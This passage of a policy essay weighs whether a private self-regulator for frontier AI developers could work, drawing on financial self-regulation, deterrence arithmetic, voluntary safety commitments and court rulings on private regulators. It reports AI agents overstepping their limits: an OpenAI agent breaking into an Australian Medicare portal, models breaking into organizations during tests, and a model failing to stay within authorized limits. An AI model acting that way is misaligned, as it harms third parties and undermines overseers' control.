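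Two SROs oversaw these sales, one for insurance companies' sales forces and one for independent advisers. In 1993 a review of client files for the SIB found that most contained too little information to show that the advice was suitable. The next year the SIB told firms to review their sales and compensate the people they had misled. Most of the urgent cases were still open when a Labour government took office in May 1997. Ministers then began publicly naming the slowest firms. Firms eventually paid about £12 billion to more than a million people.

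Gordon Brown, the new chancellor, announced within weeks that a single public regulator would replace the SROs. The SIB became the FSA that October and gained its full legal powers in 2001.

The pensions affair is an imperfect test of self-regulation, because the government had encouraged people to buy personal pensions and the SRO for independent advisers, which depended on thousands of small firms, was short of money as a result. Still, the SIB did not order a full review of the sales until six years after they began. A supervisor with more direct power over the firms might have acted sooner.

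### Failures of public supervision

The FSA had its own failure within a few years. In September 2007, customers queued to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock, a mortgage bank the FSA supervised. The FSA's internal auditors later criticized its supervision of the bank. Britain abolished the FSA in 2013 and divided its work between two new regulators.

American agencies did no better. The Office of Thrift Supervision had supervised Washington Mutual for years before closing it in September 2008, the largest bank failure in the country's history. Citigroup, whose main supervisor was the Federal Reserve, needed a government rescue that November. Supervision was mandatory for both companies, but they still made some of the same bad bets on mortgages as the investment banks in the SEC's voluntary program. As with Madoff, legal powers were of little use when examiners did not recognize the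 danger or act on it.

### Clearing houses

Some private bodies did much better. When nineteenth-century banks settled their customers' checks through a clearing house, each bank paid or received its net balance at the end of the day, so every member was exposed to the others. *The Joint Production of Confidence* (Gorton and Mullineaux, 1987) describes how clearing houses came to monitor and, in effect, regulate their members.

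If a rumor spread that a bank was in trouble, the clearing house could send in auditors and announce what they found. Its members were also clearly willing to punish one another. Gorton's *Clearinghouses and the Origin of Central Banking in the United States* (1985) counts six expulsions, two suspensions and four readmissions in the first six years of the New York clearing house, which started with about 50 members. That was a far higher expulsion rate than FINRA's in recent years, though the comparison is rough because New York's six years included the panic of 1857.

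In later panics, the clearing house also lent to its members. Suppose a bank owed the others $750,000 after the day's checks, while its own depositors were demanding cash. The bank could give the clearing house $1 million of bonds as security and receive $750,000 of "loan certificates". It could then pay the other banks with the certificates and keep its cash for depositors. If the bank failed and the bonds did not cover the debt, all the members shared the loss.

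This system had limits. New York's banks kept paying out cash through the crises of 1860, 1884, 1895 and 1896, but restricted withdrawals in the worse panics of 1873, 1893 and 1907. During panics the clearing house also stopped publishing each member's accounts and published only combined totals, so that depositors couldn't tell which banks were weakest. That may have prevented runs on banks that would otherwise have survived, but it also hid the risk from customers of banks that might fail.

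Most of New York's trust companies, which did much the same business as banks, did not belong to the clearing house. The 1907 panic became severe when depositors rushed to withdraw money from one of them, the Knickerbocker Trust, which had no direct access to loan certificates and closed on October 22. The panic then spread to other trusts and the stock market. A few years later Congress created the Federal Reserve, a public institution that could lend in a crisis.

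### Banks that guaranteed one another

Some states tried a stronger form of shared risk before the Civil War. The State Bank of Indiana opened in 1834 as a group of independent banks called branches, and eventually had 13 of them. Each branch had its own shareholders and kept its own profits, but if one failed, the others had to pay its debts. A board examined every branch two or three times a year and could restrict a branch's lending, limit its dividends or close it. One director from each branch sat on the board, along with members appointed by the state legislature.

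*An Antebellum Lesson* (Clement 2010) reports that no branch failed before the system ended in 1857. Ohio copied the arrangement in 1845 with about 34 branches. Four failed, and the others redeemed the failed branches' banknotes in full.

New York and Vermont instead collected a small percentage of each bank's capital in an insurance fund. New York's fund began with 90 banks and three state commissioners to supervise them. The commissioners could close a bank for insolvency or illegal acts, but not for taking foolish risks. In 1841 four failed banks left claims of over $1.7 million on a fund that held $572,000. New York borrowed to cover the losses, but did not finish paying creditors until 1847. People who needed money sooner often had to sell their banknotes for 30 to 50 percent less than face value.

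Weber (2011), in *Bank Liability Insurance Schemes Before 1865*, attributes the difference to the banks' power and incentive to control one another's risks. An Indiana branch had both, because it stood to lose money if another branch failed and had a vote on whether to restrain it. Indiana's guarantee covered all debts, while Ohio's covered only banknotes, and Weber thinks Indiana's bankers did better because they had more to lose. Calomiris (1990), in *Is Deposit Insurance Necessary?*, similarly concludes from experiments before the Civil War and in the 1920s that self-regulation succeeded when mutual liability made it credible, and that compulsory state insurance did not.

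Not everyone accepts this history. *Liability Insurance, Extended Liability, Branching, and Financial Stability* (Goodspeed, 2017) compares banks in neighboring counties on opposite sides of state borders, where economic conditions were similar. The longer mutual insurance had covered a county, the more likely its banks were to fail. This was true in normal years where the insurance covered all debts, and in crises where it covered only banknotes. Areas with long-standing mutual insurance also had larger withdrawals and sharper falls in lending during the panic of 1857. The economist Hartley also disputes that the guarantees in Indiana, Ohio and Iowa succeeded.

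Goodspeed's method accounts for differences between states better than a comparison of four state systems can. But his result for normal years is hard to reconcile with Indiana's record, since none of the insured branches failed. Indiana also had banks outside the system after 1852, and many of them failed, so it matters how the comparison treats them. The evidence for mutual liability is promising but rests on few cases.

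Insurance funds that were run by their members without full mutual liability have a poor record. *Lessons from the Collapse of Three State-Chartered Private Deposit Insurance Funds* (Todd 1994) reports that private deposit insurance funds failed in eight states between 1976 and 1991, from Mississippi to Rhode Island. In Ohio, a run on one Cincinnati savings institution in 1985 spread to others insured by the same fund. The Heritage Foundation's *The Ohio Banking Crisis* blames the fact that the fund was owned by the institutions it insured, which left it with very little control over them. But Indiana's bankers also had a large role in supervising themselves. A likelier explanation is that Ohio's savings institutions stood to lose mainly what they had paid into the fund, so they had less reason to insist on strict inspections.

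By February 1989, the federal insurer of savings institutions had effectively lost its authority to take on any more failed institutions, so its record was no evidence that public insurance was safer.

### Which conditions SAFA would meet

The successful bodies had few members, made them share one another's losses, and could inspect and expel them.

| Condition | New York clearing house and Indiana's banks | LIBOR panels | SAFA, as reported |
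|---|---|---|---|
| Few members | Yes: about 50 in New York at first, 13 in Indiana | Yes: at most 18 banks on a panel | Yes: three founders |
| Members share one another's losses | Yes, though in New York mainly on loans made during panics | No | No such plan |
| Power to inspect members | Yes | No regular check of answers against transactions | It would support outside testing, but its right to inspect is unclear |
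| Costly exclusion | Yes | No, because banks gained little from taking part | Unclear |

SAFA clearly meets only the first condition, which is the least useful by itself. LIBOR's panels and the groups of Nasdaq dealers were small too. How members respond to misconduct depends on who bears the loss. The other Indiana branches stood to lose when one branch lent recklessly, whereas most of the loss from a bank's lies about LIBOR fell on borrowers and investors, and other banks might even profit.

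SAFA's founders could create some shared liability by contract. Suppose each put $1 billion into a fund for people harmed by any member's model, and they agreed to divide the cost equally. If one member's model caused $1.5 billion of damage, the other two would lose $500 million each. They would therefore want to see that member's test results before the model was released, and they would have the expertise to understand them. A scandal at one AI developer might hurt the others even without a fund, but nobody can set the size of that loss in advance.

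A fund would have limits. A catastrophe could cost far more than $3 billion, and members might dispute whether a model had caused the harm. Shared liability would also give all three a reason to keep an accident secret, as New York's banks kept the accounts of weak members secret. Victims would need a claims process that the members did not control, and someone outside the group would need access to incident records.

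Inspection would be easier to arrange. The White House accord leaves each company to choose its own auditor, but the founders could instead give SAFA a contractual right to test their models and read the underlying records. SAFA's inspectors would have a harder job than a clearing house's auditors, who could count a bank's gold and estimate what its loans were worth. INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* points out that finance can draw on data from past crises, while AI has no such history. It concludes that technology companies need both strict internal controls and outside oversight.

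A serious threat of exclusion is the hardest condition to reproduce. A bank expelled from the clearing house lost the easiest way to settle its customers' checks, and the public learned that other bankers no longer trusted it. A developer that left SAFA would keep its models, customers and computing power. Leaving would hurt the developer only if government agencies, insurers or large customers required membership.

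The case of the Knickerbocker Trust also suggests that even a strict SAFA would have no power over developers that never joined, possibly including Meta. If one of those released a dangerous model, SAFA's members could do little except defend against it.

Indiana's system also had some public backing, because the legislature appointed members to its board. Before Congress passes a law, SAFA could copy this by giving CAISI, the government's AI testing office, a seat on its board and access to every test result. CAISI would still have no power to stop a release, but it could warn other agencies and Congress if the members ignored a bad result.

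## Whether AI developers have the same reasons to comply

A customer who loses money through a broker can complain to the firm or to FINRA, demand compensation, or move the account. These pressures act on brokerages before any examiner arrives, and FINRA relies on them for much of its information. Most of these pressures are weaker for frontier AI developers.

### Brokers and developers compared

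| | Brokerages | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | Mostly the firm's own customers | Customers, but also outsiders who never chose the product |
| Can victims complain? | Usually, and FINRA assessed about 15,000 investor complaints in 2025 | Often not, because they may not know what happened or whose model did it |
| How soon harm shows | Often within months, though Madoff's fraud lasted for decades | Within hours for some accidents, but a hidden weakness may not show until someone exploits it |
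| Number of firms | About 3,200 | Perhaps a dozen |
| Gain from moving first | Usually small | Customers, investors and a head start on the next model |
| Could the firm pay for the damage? | Usually, since the median misconduct settlement was $40,000 | Yes for ordinary accidents, no for a catastrophe |

The biggest difference is who bears the harm. The DeMarzo model assumes that the victims are clients who can leave, but an AI agent can also harm organizations that are not the developer's clients. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health system. The agent was looking for data on medical spending, and it would have made no difference whether Services Australia was an OpenAI customer.

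Services Australia also couldn't complain about the breach, because it didn't know about it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not emailed the agency. A cheated investor, by contrast, has an account statement that might show something is wrong.

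Finance has also been slow to detect wrongdoing, as in the Stanford and Madoff frauds. But a brokerage rarely gains much by being two weeks ahead of its rivals, so it has less reason than an AI developer to break a rule in a hurry.

Courts are limited in what they can do because a developer could not pay for a catastrophe (last row of the table). Some legal scholars would therefore let courts impose punitive damages, which a developer could afford, for "near misses", accidents that did little harm but could have done a great deal. Thomas objects that the law would have to define a near miss and keep the definition up to date as models change. The Medicare breach shows how difficult this is. Australian officials rated its impact as "low", but their prime minister called for a task force.

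### Omarova's community of fate

Companies sometimes restrain themselves even when their customers are not the ones at risk. In *Wall Street as Community of Fate*, the legal scholar Omarova (2011) attributes this to the companies' belief that they will succeed or fail together. Her main examples are nuclear power and chemicals.

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979 injured nobody, but it cost more than $1 billion to clean up and led to calls to abolish nuclear power. Plant owners feared that another accident at any plant would put them all out of business. They could not move their reactors to a friendlier country, and by December they had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

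Chemical companies had a similar shock in December 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed as many as 4,000 people. The Canadian industry launched a safety program called Responsible Care the following year, and American companies adopted it in 1988. Chemical companies were used to cooperating because they bought many of their materials from one another. The heads of the largest American producers chaired the trade association that ran the program, so smaller firms found the program harder to dismiss.

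From these cases Omarova draws several conditions that make self-regulation more likely:

- a disaster has destroyed public confidence in the industry
- the danger is to life or health, and organized groups keep the public's attention on it
- government credibly threatens to step in
- the companies resemble or depend on one another
- respected executives lead the effort
- companies believe that carrying on as before would ruin them all

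She argued that large financial firms lacked most of these, even after the 2008 crisis. Their losses spread through the economy without an identifiable victim, people disagreed about who was to blame, and few public-interest groups could follow the technical arguments. Above all, the firms expected government to rescue them. She wanted to withdraw public support from institutions that dealt in complex financial risks and make them insure one another. She also wanted government to keep strong powers over them, so her argument does not support self-regulation without a supervisor.

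Omarova set out to explain why the nuclear and chemical programs began, not to test whether they worked. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested Responsible Care and found that its members improved their environmental performance more slowly than chemical companies that stayed out. The program had no serious penalties at the time, and some companies may have joined for the sake of their reputation. Companies can therefore found a self-regulatory body because they believe they share a fate, even if some of them don't follow its rules.

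Zaring, in *Fateful Bankers*, accepts that Wall Street had a long tradition of acting together against panics. But he doubts that the nuclear example fits finance, because a nuclear accident spreads blame to other companies, while a bank failure spreads insolvency. He also doubts that a threat of regulation will unite an industry that has seen government fail to carry out such threats. Schwarcz, in *Financial Industry Self-Regulation*, likes the idea of making firms insure one another, but thinks the scheme should be international and should not wholly replace the public safety net.

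### Would one developer's accident hurt the rest?

AI developers are closer to the nuclear case than to the banking one. If one developer went bankrupt, the others would probably pick up its customers. One developer's problems would hurt the others only if they were blamed too.

The Medicare breach in Australia is a small test of whether one AI developer's failure affects its rivals. OpenAI caused the breach, but Anthropic also had to answer questions at the parliamentary inquiry. The government is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the affair has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. Such a law would presumably bind OpenAI's rivals too. In an August survey, before the breach became public, 44 percent of Australians already saw AI as a risk and 17 percent saw it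 as an opportunity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

In answer to the inquiry, Anthropic said it had found no similar cases involving Australian government websites. That may well be true, and it is also what a competitor would want customers to hear. After a moderate accident, a rival can gain business by looking safer, even though it shares the political damage. Plant owners after Three Mile Island had much less to gain from another owner's accident, because the public was questioning nuclear power itself.

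Several of Omarova's other conditions are also only partly met. Some prominent leaders in the industry do want restraint. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September call for a slower pace, as did Elon Musk. But Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who sells chips to most of the industry, called the warnings irresponsible and thanked President Trump for "seeing through" them. Developers who hear this have little reason to think Washington would shut the industry down.

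The companies also differ more than nuclear operators did. Cohere's Aidan Gomez accused the largest American laboratories of forming a "cartel". Mistral, a French developer that releases its models' parameters, told Axios that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe would itself be a risk (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Developers that disagree about what is dangerous will find it hard to punish one another for dangerous conduct.

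A law could create some of the solidarity that AI developers lack. Under one proposal, called "private governance", companies that join a government-certified private regulator get protection from lawsuits. If the regulator loses its certification because of one member's safety failure, every member loses the protection. One weakness, Thomas notes, is that the plan allows regulators with very few members. A company in a two-member regulator has little to fear from its peer and could help pick lax rules. Requiring a minimum number of members would help, though with only a dozen frontier developers there may be room for just one such regulator.

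### How large a fine would have to be

When shared fate is weak, a regulator needs penalties. To deter a company that weighs only money, the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it must exceed what the company would gain by breaking the rule.

Suppose a developer is earning revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year, or $2.5 billion every two weeks. If a tenth of two weeks' revenue depends on releasing a new model two weeks early, and skipping a required safety test makes that possible, then skipping the test is worth $250 million in revenue.

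The European Union's AI Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with annual turnover of $65 billion, the cap would be $1.95 billion.

| Chance of detection | Fine needed to cancel the gain | Average cost to the developer of the EU's maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.5 billion | $195 million |
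| 13% | $1.92 billion | $254 million |
| 50% | $500 million | $975 million |

At a 10 percent chance of detection, a developer that cheated would still come out $55 million ahead on average, even if it faced the EU's maximum fine. At 13 percent, it would lose money on average. Better records can raise the chance of detection without any change in the law. If an inspector could compare a complete log of tests with the model on sale, and the chance of detection rose from 10 to 50 percent, a fine one-fifth as large would deter equally well. That matters because regulators seldom impose the maximum, and courts are more likely to uphold a moderate fine.

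American state penalties are far too small to work this way. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, so even if the state caught the developer every time, it would have to prove 250 separate violations to cancel the gain. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the law does not make clear what counts as a violation when a company departs from its own safety framework. If each of the 14 days counted as a separate violation, the penalties would total at most $14 million.

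Records can replace large fines only if the penalty for a missing record is close to the penalty for whatever the record might have shown. A developer that faced a $500 million fine for skipping a test and a $1 million fine for a missing log would delete the log.

The example is simplified. Some of the $250 million would go on computing power and other costs, so the profit from cheating would be smaller, and a company may value its reputation or its employees' good opinion. The example could also overstate the maximum fine, because the EU calculates its cap from turnover in the previous financial year, when a fast-growing developer may have been much smaller. If that turnover was $20 billion, the cap would be $600 million, and the chance of detection would have to exceed 42 percent.

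The gain could also last much longer than two weeks. If the customers won by an early release stayed for a year, they would bring in $6.5 billion. The EU's maximum fine would then not deter the developer even if detection were certain, so a regulator would have to stop the release.

### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

Voluntary commitments carry no fines, so they show how far concern for reputation alone can get companies to comply. In 2023 fifteen AI companies made eight promises to the Biden White House, including to have outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities and to protect the models' parameters, or weights, from theft. Apple signed in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence that each company had kept its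 promises.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed by the end of 2024, and the companies may have done more. A company has good reason not to describe its defenses against theft. Some of the signatories also built few models of their own and so had few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the promises had changed what companies did, since a company might have tested its models anyway. But the White House had set up no way to check whether companies kept their promises, so outsiders might not have been able to tell which ones did.

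The six companies that were then members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. Membership may have encouraged them to do more, or the Forum may have attracted large companies with big safety teams.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a more demanding promise. Each would publish a safety framework identifying the risks it considered intolerable. According to the law firm Freshfields, they also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts four companies that joined later and twelve that had published a framework. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found in February 2025 that most of the original sixteen, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to meet every part of the promise.

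Stelling and her co-authors at the nonprofit SaferAI graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The scores are low partly because the study held a new industry to the standards of older ones, and a company may do more than its framework describes. But a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so developers could have scored much higher by adopting methods their rivals already used.

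The gap was widest in governance, where the median score was 20 percent and the same exercise would produce 75 percent. Companies can appoint a senior risk officer or involve internal auditors without new scientific research, yet seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Brokerages, by contrast, must have a chief compliance officer even if they see no need for one.

Stelling and colleagues also found promises worded so loosely that they would be hard to break. Many frameworks say that a company "may consider" an important step such as a pause. Several measure a model's risk against what competitors have already released, so one company's lower standard can give others an excuse to lower theirs. Some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear explanation. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies may change their approach but should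 give their reasons in public.

### Conduct in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards that more dangerous models require. It removed a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This exception means the policy gives the least protection when competition is closest.

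In July, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped promises to pause at danger thresholds. Axios notes that several of the seven reviewers are known for their concern about advanced AI, so they may have judged the changes harshly. Thomas would say that the companies had no choice while their rivals were free to continue. If he is right, the companies should welcome a pause rule that applied to everyone, and Congress could test this by proposing one.

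OpenAI's handling of the Medicare breach shows how a company treats bad news when no law sets a deadline.

| 2026, Australian time | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 19 | An OpenAI agent enters the Medicare statistics portal and retrieves some non-public data |
| August 12 | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public mailbox for security tips at 2:42 a.m. |
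| September 11 | Services Australia's staff notice the email in the afternoon |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

OpenAI had known for at least 29 days when it sent the email. If California's 15-day limit had applied, OpenAI would have had to report by August 27. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon apologized in October and said the company had learned to warn people even when it had only partial information. There was no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

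The government was also slow, taking nine days to tell the prime minister's office. According to Information Age, an official at Services Australia also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without the agency's agreement. A public body that has suffered a breach can want secrecy as much as the company that caused it, so a reporting rule should require reports to go to someone other than the victim.

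However, AI developers have disclosed some incidents themselves. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records after the attack on Hugging Face, and reported it although nobody outside the company seems to have suspected it. By October it had informed more than 100 organizations of incidents involving its agents. Information Age reports that the search covered about 50 petabytes of data and was costing more than $500,000 a day. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests.

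Both companies also accepted some delay. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorized limits in internal tests.

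These decisions probably cost a great deal, and a developer that cared only about money, as in the deterrence example above, would not have made all of them. But most followed an embarrassing incident, and the companies decided for themselves when to pause and resume. An outside inspector could not have told whether a pause was long enough.

Embedded evaluators might change that. In September Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. An evaluator inside a company could see a problem before the company had decided how to describe it. These promises would be worth more if the companies could not end the arrangement after an unwelcome report.

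More companies have since made similar promises. Ten developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, signed a "Paris call for AI safety and security" with six governments. They agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit reports that Google and Meta had not signed and that nobody had explained how the signatories would enforce the agreement.

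### Paying one's own assessor

Outside testing helps only if the tester is willing to report a failure. Nguyen and colleagues compared industry-funded evaluators to credit-rating agencies. Economists have measured how much it matters that bond issuers pay those agencies.

The rating agency Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's went on charging investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings on average. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose to about the same level as Moody's, and they rose more for bonds that promised it larger fees. The higher ratings were not necessarily wrong, but the bonds were the same and the main change was who paid.

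Competition among agencies can make the problem worse. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings that predicted defaults less well. An issuer with three agencies to choose from can more easily drop a strict one. Competition from an agency paid by investors, such as Egan-Jones, seems to have the opposite effect. Xia (2014) found that Standard & Poor's ratings became more responsive to a company's credit risk after Egan-Jones began to cover the same company.

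The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from pollution audits. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the state regulator, that changed this for a random group of factories. The regulator assigned each of these factories an auditor at random, a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the legal limit, and the factories began to pollute less. The experiment made all these changes together, so it can't show which mattered most.

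Under the White House accord, each of the six companies hires its own auditor, as in Gujarat's old system. The companies could adopt Gujarat's new system without waiting for Congress. Each would pay into a common fund, CAISI would assign auditors from an approved list, and a second team would repeat a few of each auditor's tests.

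## Whether an AI self-regulator could enforce its rules

An auditor's report of a failed safety test changes little unless somebody can act on it. FINRA can act because a brokerage it expels can no longer trade securities with the public. Congress built up that power slowly. The Maloney Act of 1938 did not force brokerages to join NASD, FINRA's predecessor, but it let NASD forbid its members to give nonmembers the discounts that dealers gave one another. This made it hard for nonmembers to profit from selling new issues. From the 1960s the SEC regulated nonmembers directly, but Congress ended that option in 1983, and membership became practically compulsory.

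An AI developer doesn't need to belong to a self-regulatory body to do business. It can start selling access to a model from its own website as soon as the model is ready, so the body would need something other than membership to withhold from developers that break its rules.

### What an AI body could withhold

| What the developer would lose | Does it take a new statute? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
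| Permission to release a model | Yes | A mistaken refusal could cost a company billions of dollars |
| Government contracts | No, if the president orders agencies to buy only from developers that comply | Most developers' revenue comes from elsewhere |
| Cloud computing | Not if each cloud company decides alone; yes to make all of them refuse | Developers with their own data centers would hardly notice |
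| A safety certificate | No, but only a law could make the certificate compulsory | Customers may not care about it |
| Insurance | No, but only a law could make developers buy it | Insurers can't cover a catastrophe |

Permission to release a model is the closest equivalent to FINRA membership. The Commerce Department's export controls briefly took an Anthropic model off the market, but no private body can invoke those controls.

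The purchasing rule is the easiest to introduce, and Thomas wants the president to adopt it before Congress acts. Its force depends on how much the government buys. A developer that gets $400 million of its $20 billion annual revenue from federal agencies risks losing 2 percent of its sales, and it might accept that loss to keep a profitable release on schedule. The developer could lose more sales if the rule also stopped federal contractors from using its models in their government work.

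Cutting off computing power would hurt a developer that rents it, but some providers are also the developer's competitors. Google, for example, sells computing power to Anthropic and competes with it. If SAFA asked Google to cut off a rival, the rival could call it a boycott.

Certificates and insurance would work best together. An insurer could charge less to cover a certified model, or refuse to cover an uncertified one. A hospital or bank might then refuse to use a model that its insurer won't cover. That would put pressure on developers that sell to cautious businesses, but little on those that sell mainly to the public.

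### The private nondelegation doctrine

A private body uses no government power when it publishes a test and invites developers to take it. A constitutional difficulty arises when the law punishes developers who refuse. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress and executive power to the president, and neither may hand that power to a private body without supervising that body. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a federal telecommunications program that used a private administrator, because the administrator only made recommendations and the Federal Communications Commission made the final decisions. A private body must work "subordinately" to an agency that has "authority and surveillance" over it.

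The brokerage Alpine Securities has tested this doctrine against FINRA. In March 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money, and it imposed a permanent bar. Alpine appealed within FINRA and, that October, sued in federal court. In April 2023, while the internal appeal was pending, FINRA began a faster proceeding to expel the firm. According to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*, FINRA had concluded that Alpine had broken a cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times.

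On November 22, 2024, the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia, known as the D.C. Circuit, ruled two to one that FINRA could not expel Alpine through the fast proceeding before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A brokerage that loses its entire business may not survive long enough to benefit from a successful appeal. The court let the proceeding itself continue. The ruling was preliminary. Alpine wanted the proceeding stopped while the courts considered its claims, so the judges considered only whether Alpine was likely to win and whether it would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. They did not reach its main constitutional challenges, as Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024) points out.

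FINRA then changed its rules so that expedited expulsions must wait for SEC review. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025, and the case went back to the trial court. In 2026 Judge Beryl Howell dismissed it, ruling for FINRA on seven of eight counts and finding that she lacked jurisdiction over the eighth. She held that FINRA is a private entity and that many of its actions have no legal effect until the SEC approves them. Alpine could still appeal.

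The D.C. Circuit's holding covers only one sanction in one kind of proceeding, but an AI self-regulator would need that sanction most. A large developer could survive a month's delay to one model more easily than a brokerage could survive expulsion, so a court might see less irreparable harm. The developer would reply that a new model loses much of its value within months.

Horse racing has produced a sharper conflict. In 2020 Congress gave a private Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority power over doping and track safety, and made the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) its supervisor. At first the FTC could not question the Authority's policy choices, and it said so when people objected to a rule on horseshoes. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down that arrangement in 2022. Congress then let the FTC change any of the Authority's rules, and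 every appeals court that has considered the amended law has accepted this part of it.

The courts disagree about enforcement. On June 11, 2026, the Fifth Circuit held in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (Duncan, 2026) that the Authority's enforcement powers are unconstitutional, because it can investigate, search, issue subpoenas, impose fines and sue without the FTC's agreement. The FTC can overturn a penalty afterwards, but Duncan, who wrote the opinion, reasons that by then the private body has already enforced the rules. People who settle may never get a decision from the FTC. Duncan compares the Authority to car enthusiasts whom a city allows to stop speeding drivers and write tickets. Even if the mayor could cancel the fines, he argues, everyone would say that the enthusiasts were enforcing the speed limit.

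One of his examples shows why the timing matters. A veterinarian forgot to remove two buckets of a newly banned substance from his trailer. The Authority's investigators searched the trailer, fined him $5,000 and banned him from practicing for 14 months. Penalties like these take effect at once unless a judge or the FTC chooses to suspend them.

Six months earlier, the Sixth Circuit upheld the same law in *State of Oklahoma et al. v. United States et al* (2025). It concluded that the FTC has the final say over both rules and enforcement, since it can review penalties afresh and write rules that limit how the Authority enforces. The Supreme Court docket for the challengers' appeal, *Oklahoma, et al., Petitioners v. United States, et al* (2026), lists a petition filed on May 15. The Authority certified the length of its response on August 28 (*Certificate of Compliance*, 2026). A third court,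 the Eighth Circuit, had upheld the law in 2024 and was reconsidering it in the summer of 2026. Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update* says that Supreme Court review is likely because of the conflict between the courts, and that the law remains in effect in the meantime.

Thomas's design is legally safer than the horse-racing law in one respect, because his supervisor could bring its own cases against developers. But his self-regulatory organization (SRO) would investigate developers and impose lighter penalties before the supervisor had reviewed the case, and the Fifth Circuit might object to that. A developer based in Texas could probably bring its challenge in that circuit, unless Congress sent all such cases to one court, as the Cato Institute recommends for decisions that exclude a company from the market.

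Congress could answer most of Duncan's objections by letting the supervisor stop or take over any investigation, approve subpoenas in advance, and decide whether a penalty takes effect during an appeal. These powers would slow the SRO down a little and would also let an official halt an investigation for political reasons.

### Presidential control and the Appointments Clause

That danger grew on June 29, 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had dismissed two FTC commissioners in March 2025 without citing any of the grounds the law required for removal. The Court ruled 6–3 that he could, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected the heads of independent agencies.

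The Court decided only the FTC's case, but National Law Review's *The House Is White* says the reasoning may extend to the SEC and similar agencies. The Federal Reserve may be an exception. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four to leave in place an injunction that keeps Lisa Cook on the Fed's board while her case continues. Bracewell's *Spring 2026 Supreme Court Decisions* (2026) reports that the Court emphasized the Fed's unique history of independence, a history that a new AI agency could hardly claim.

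Thomas relies on the board to keep the SRO independent, but a president who disliked the SRO could appoint a supervisor who rejected its rules and dropped its cases. The board could then only keep testing and, if the statute allowed, publish the results.

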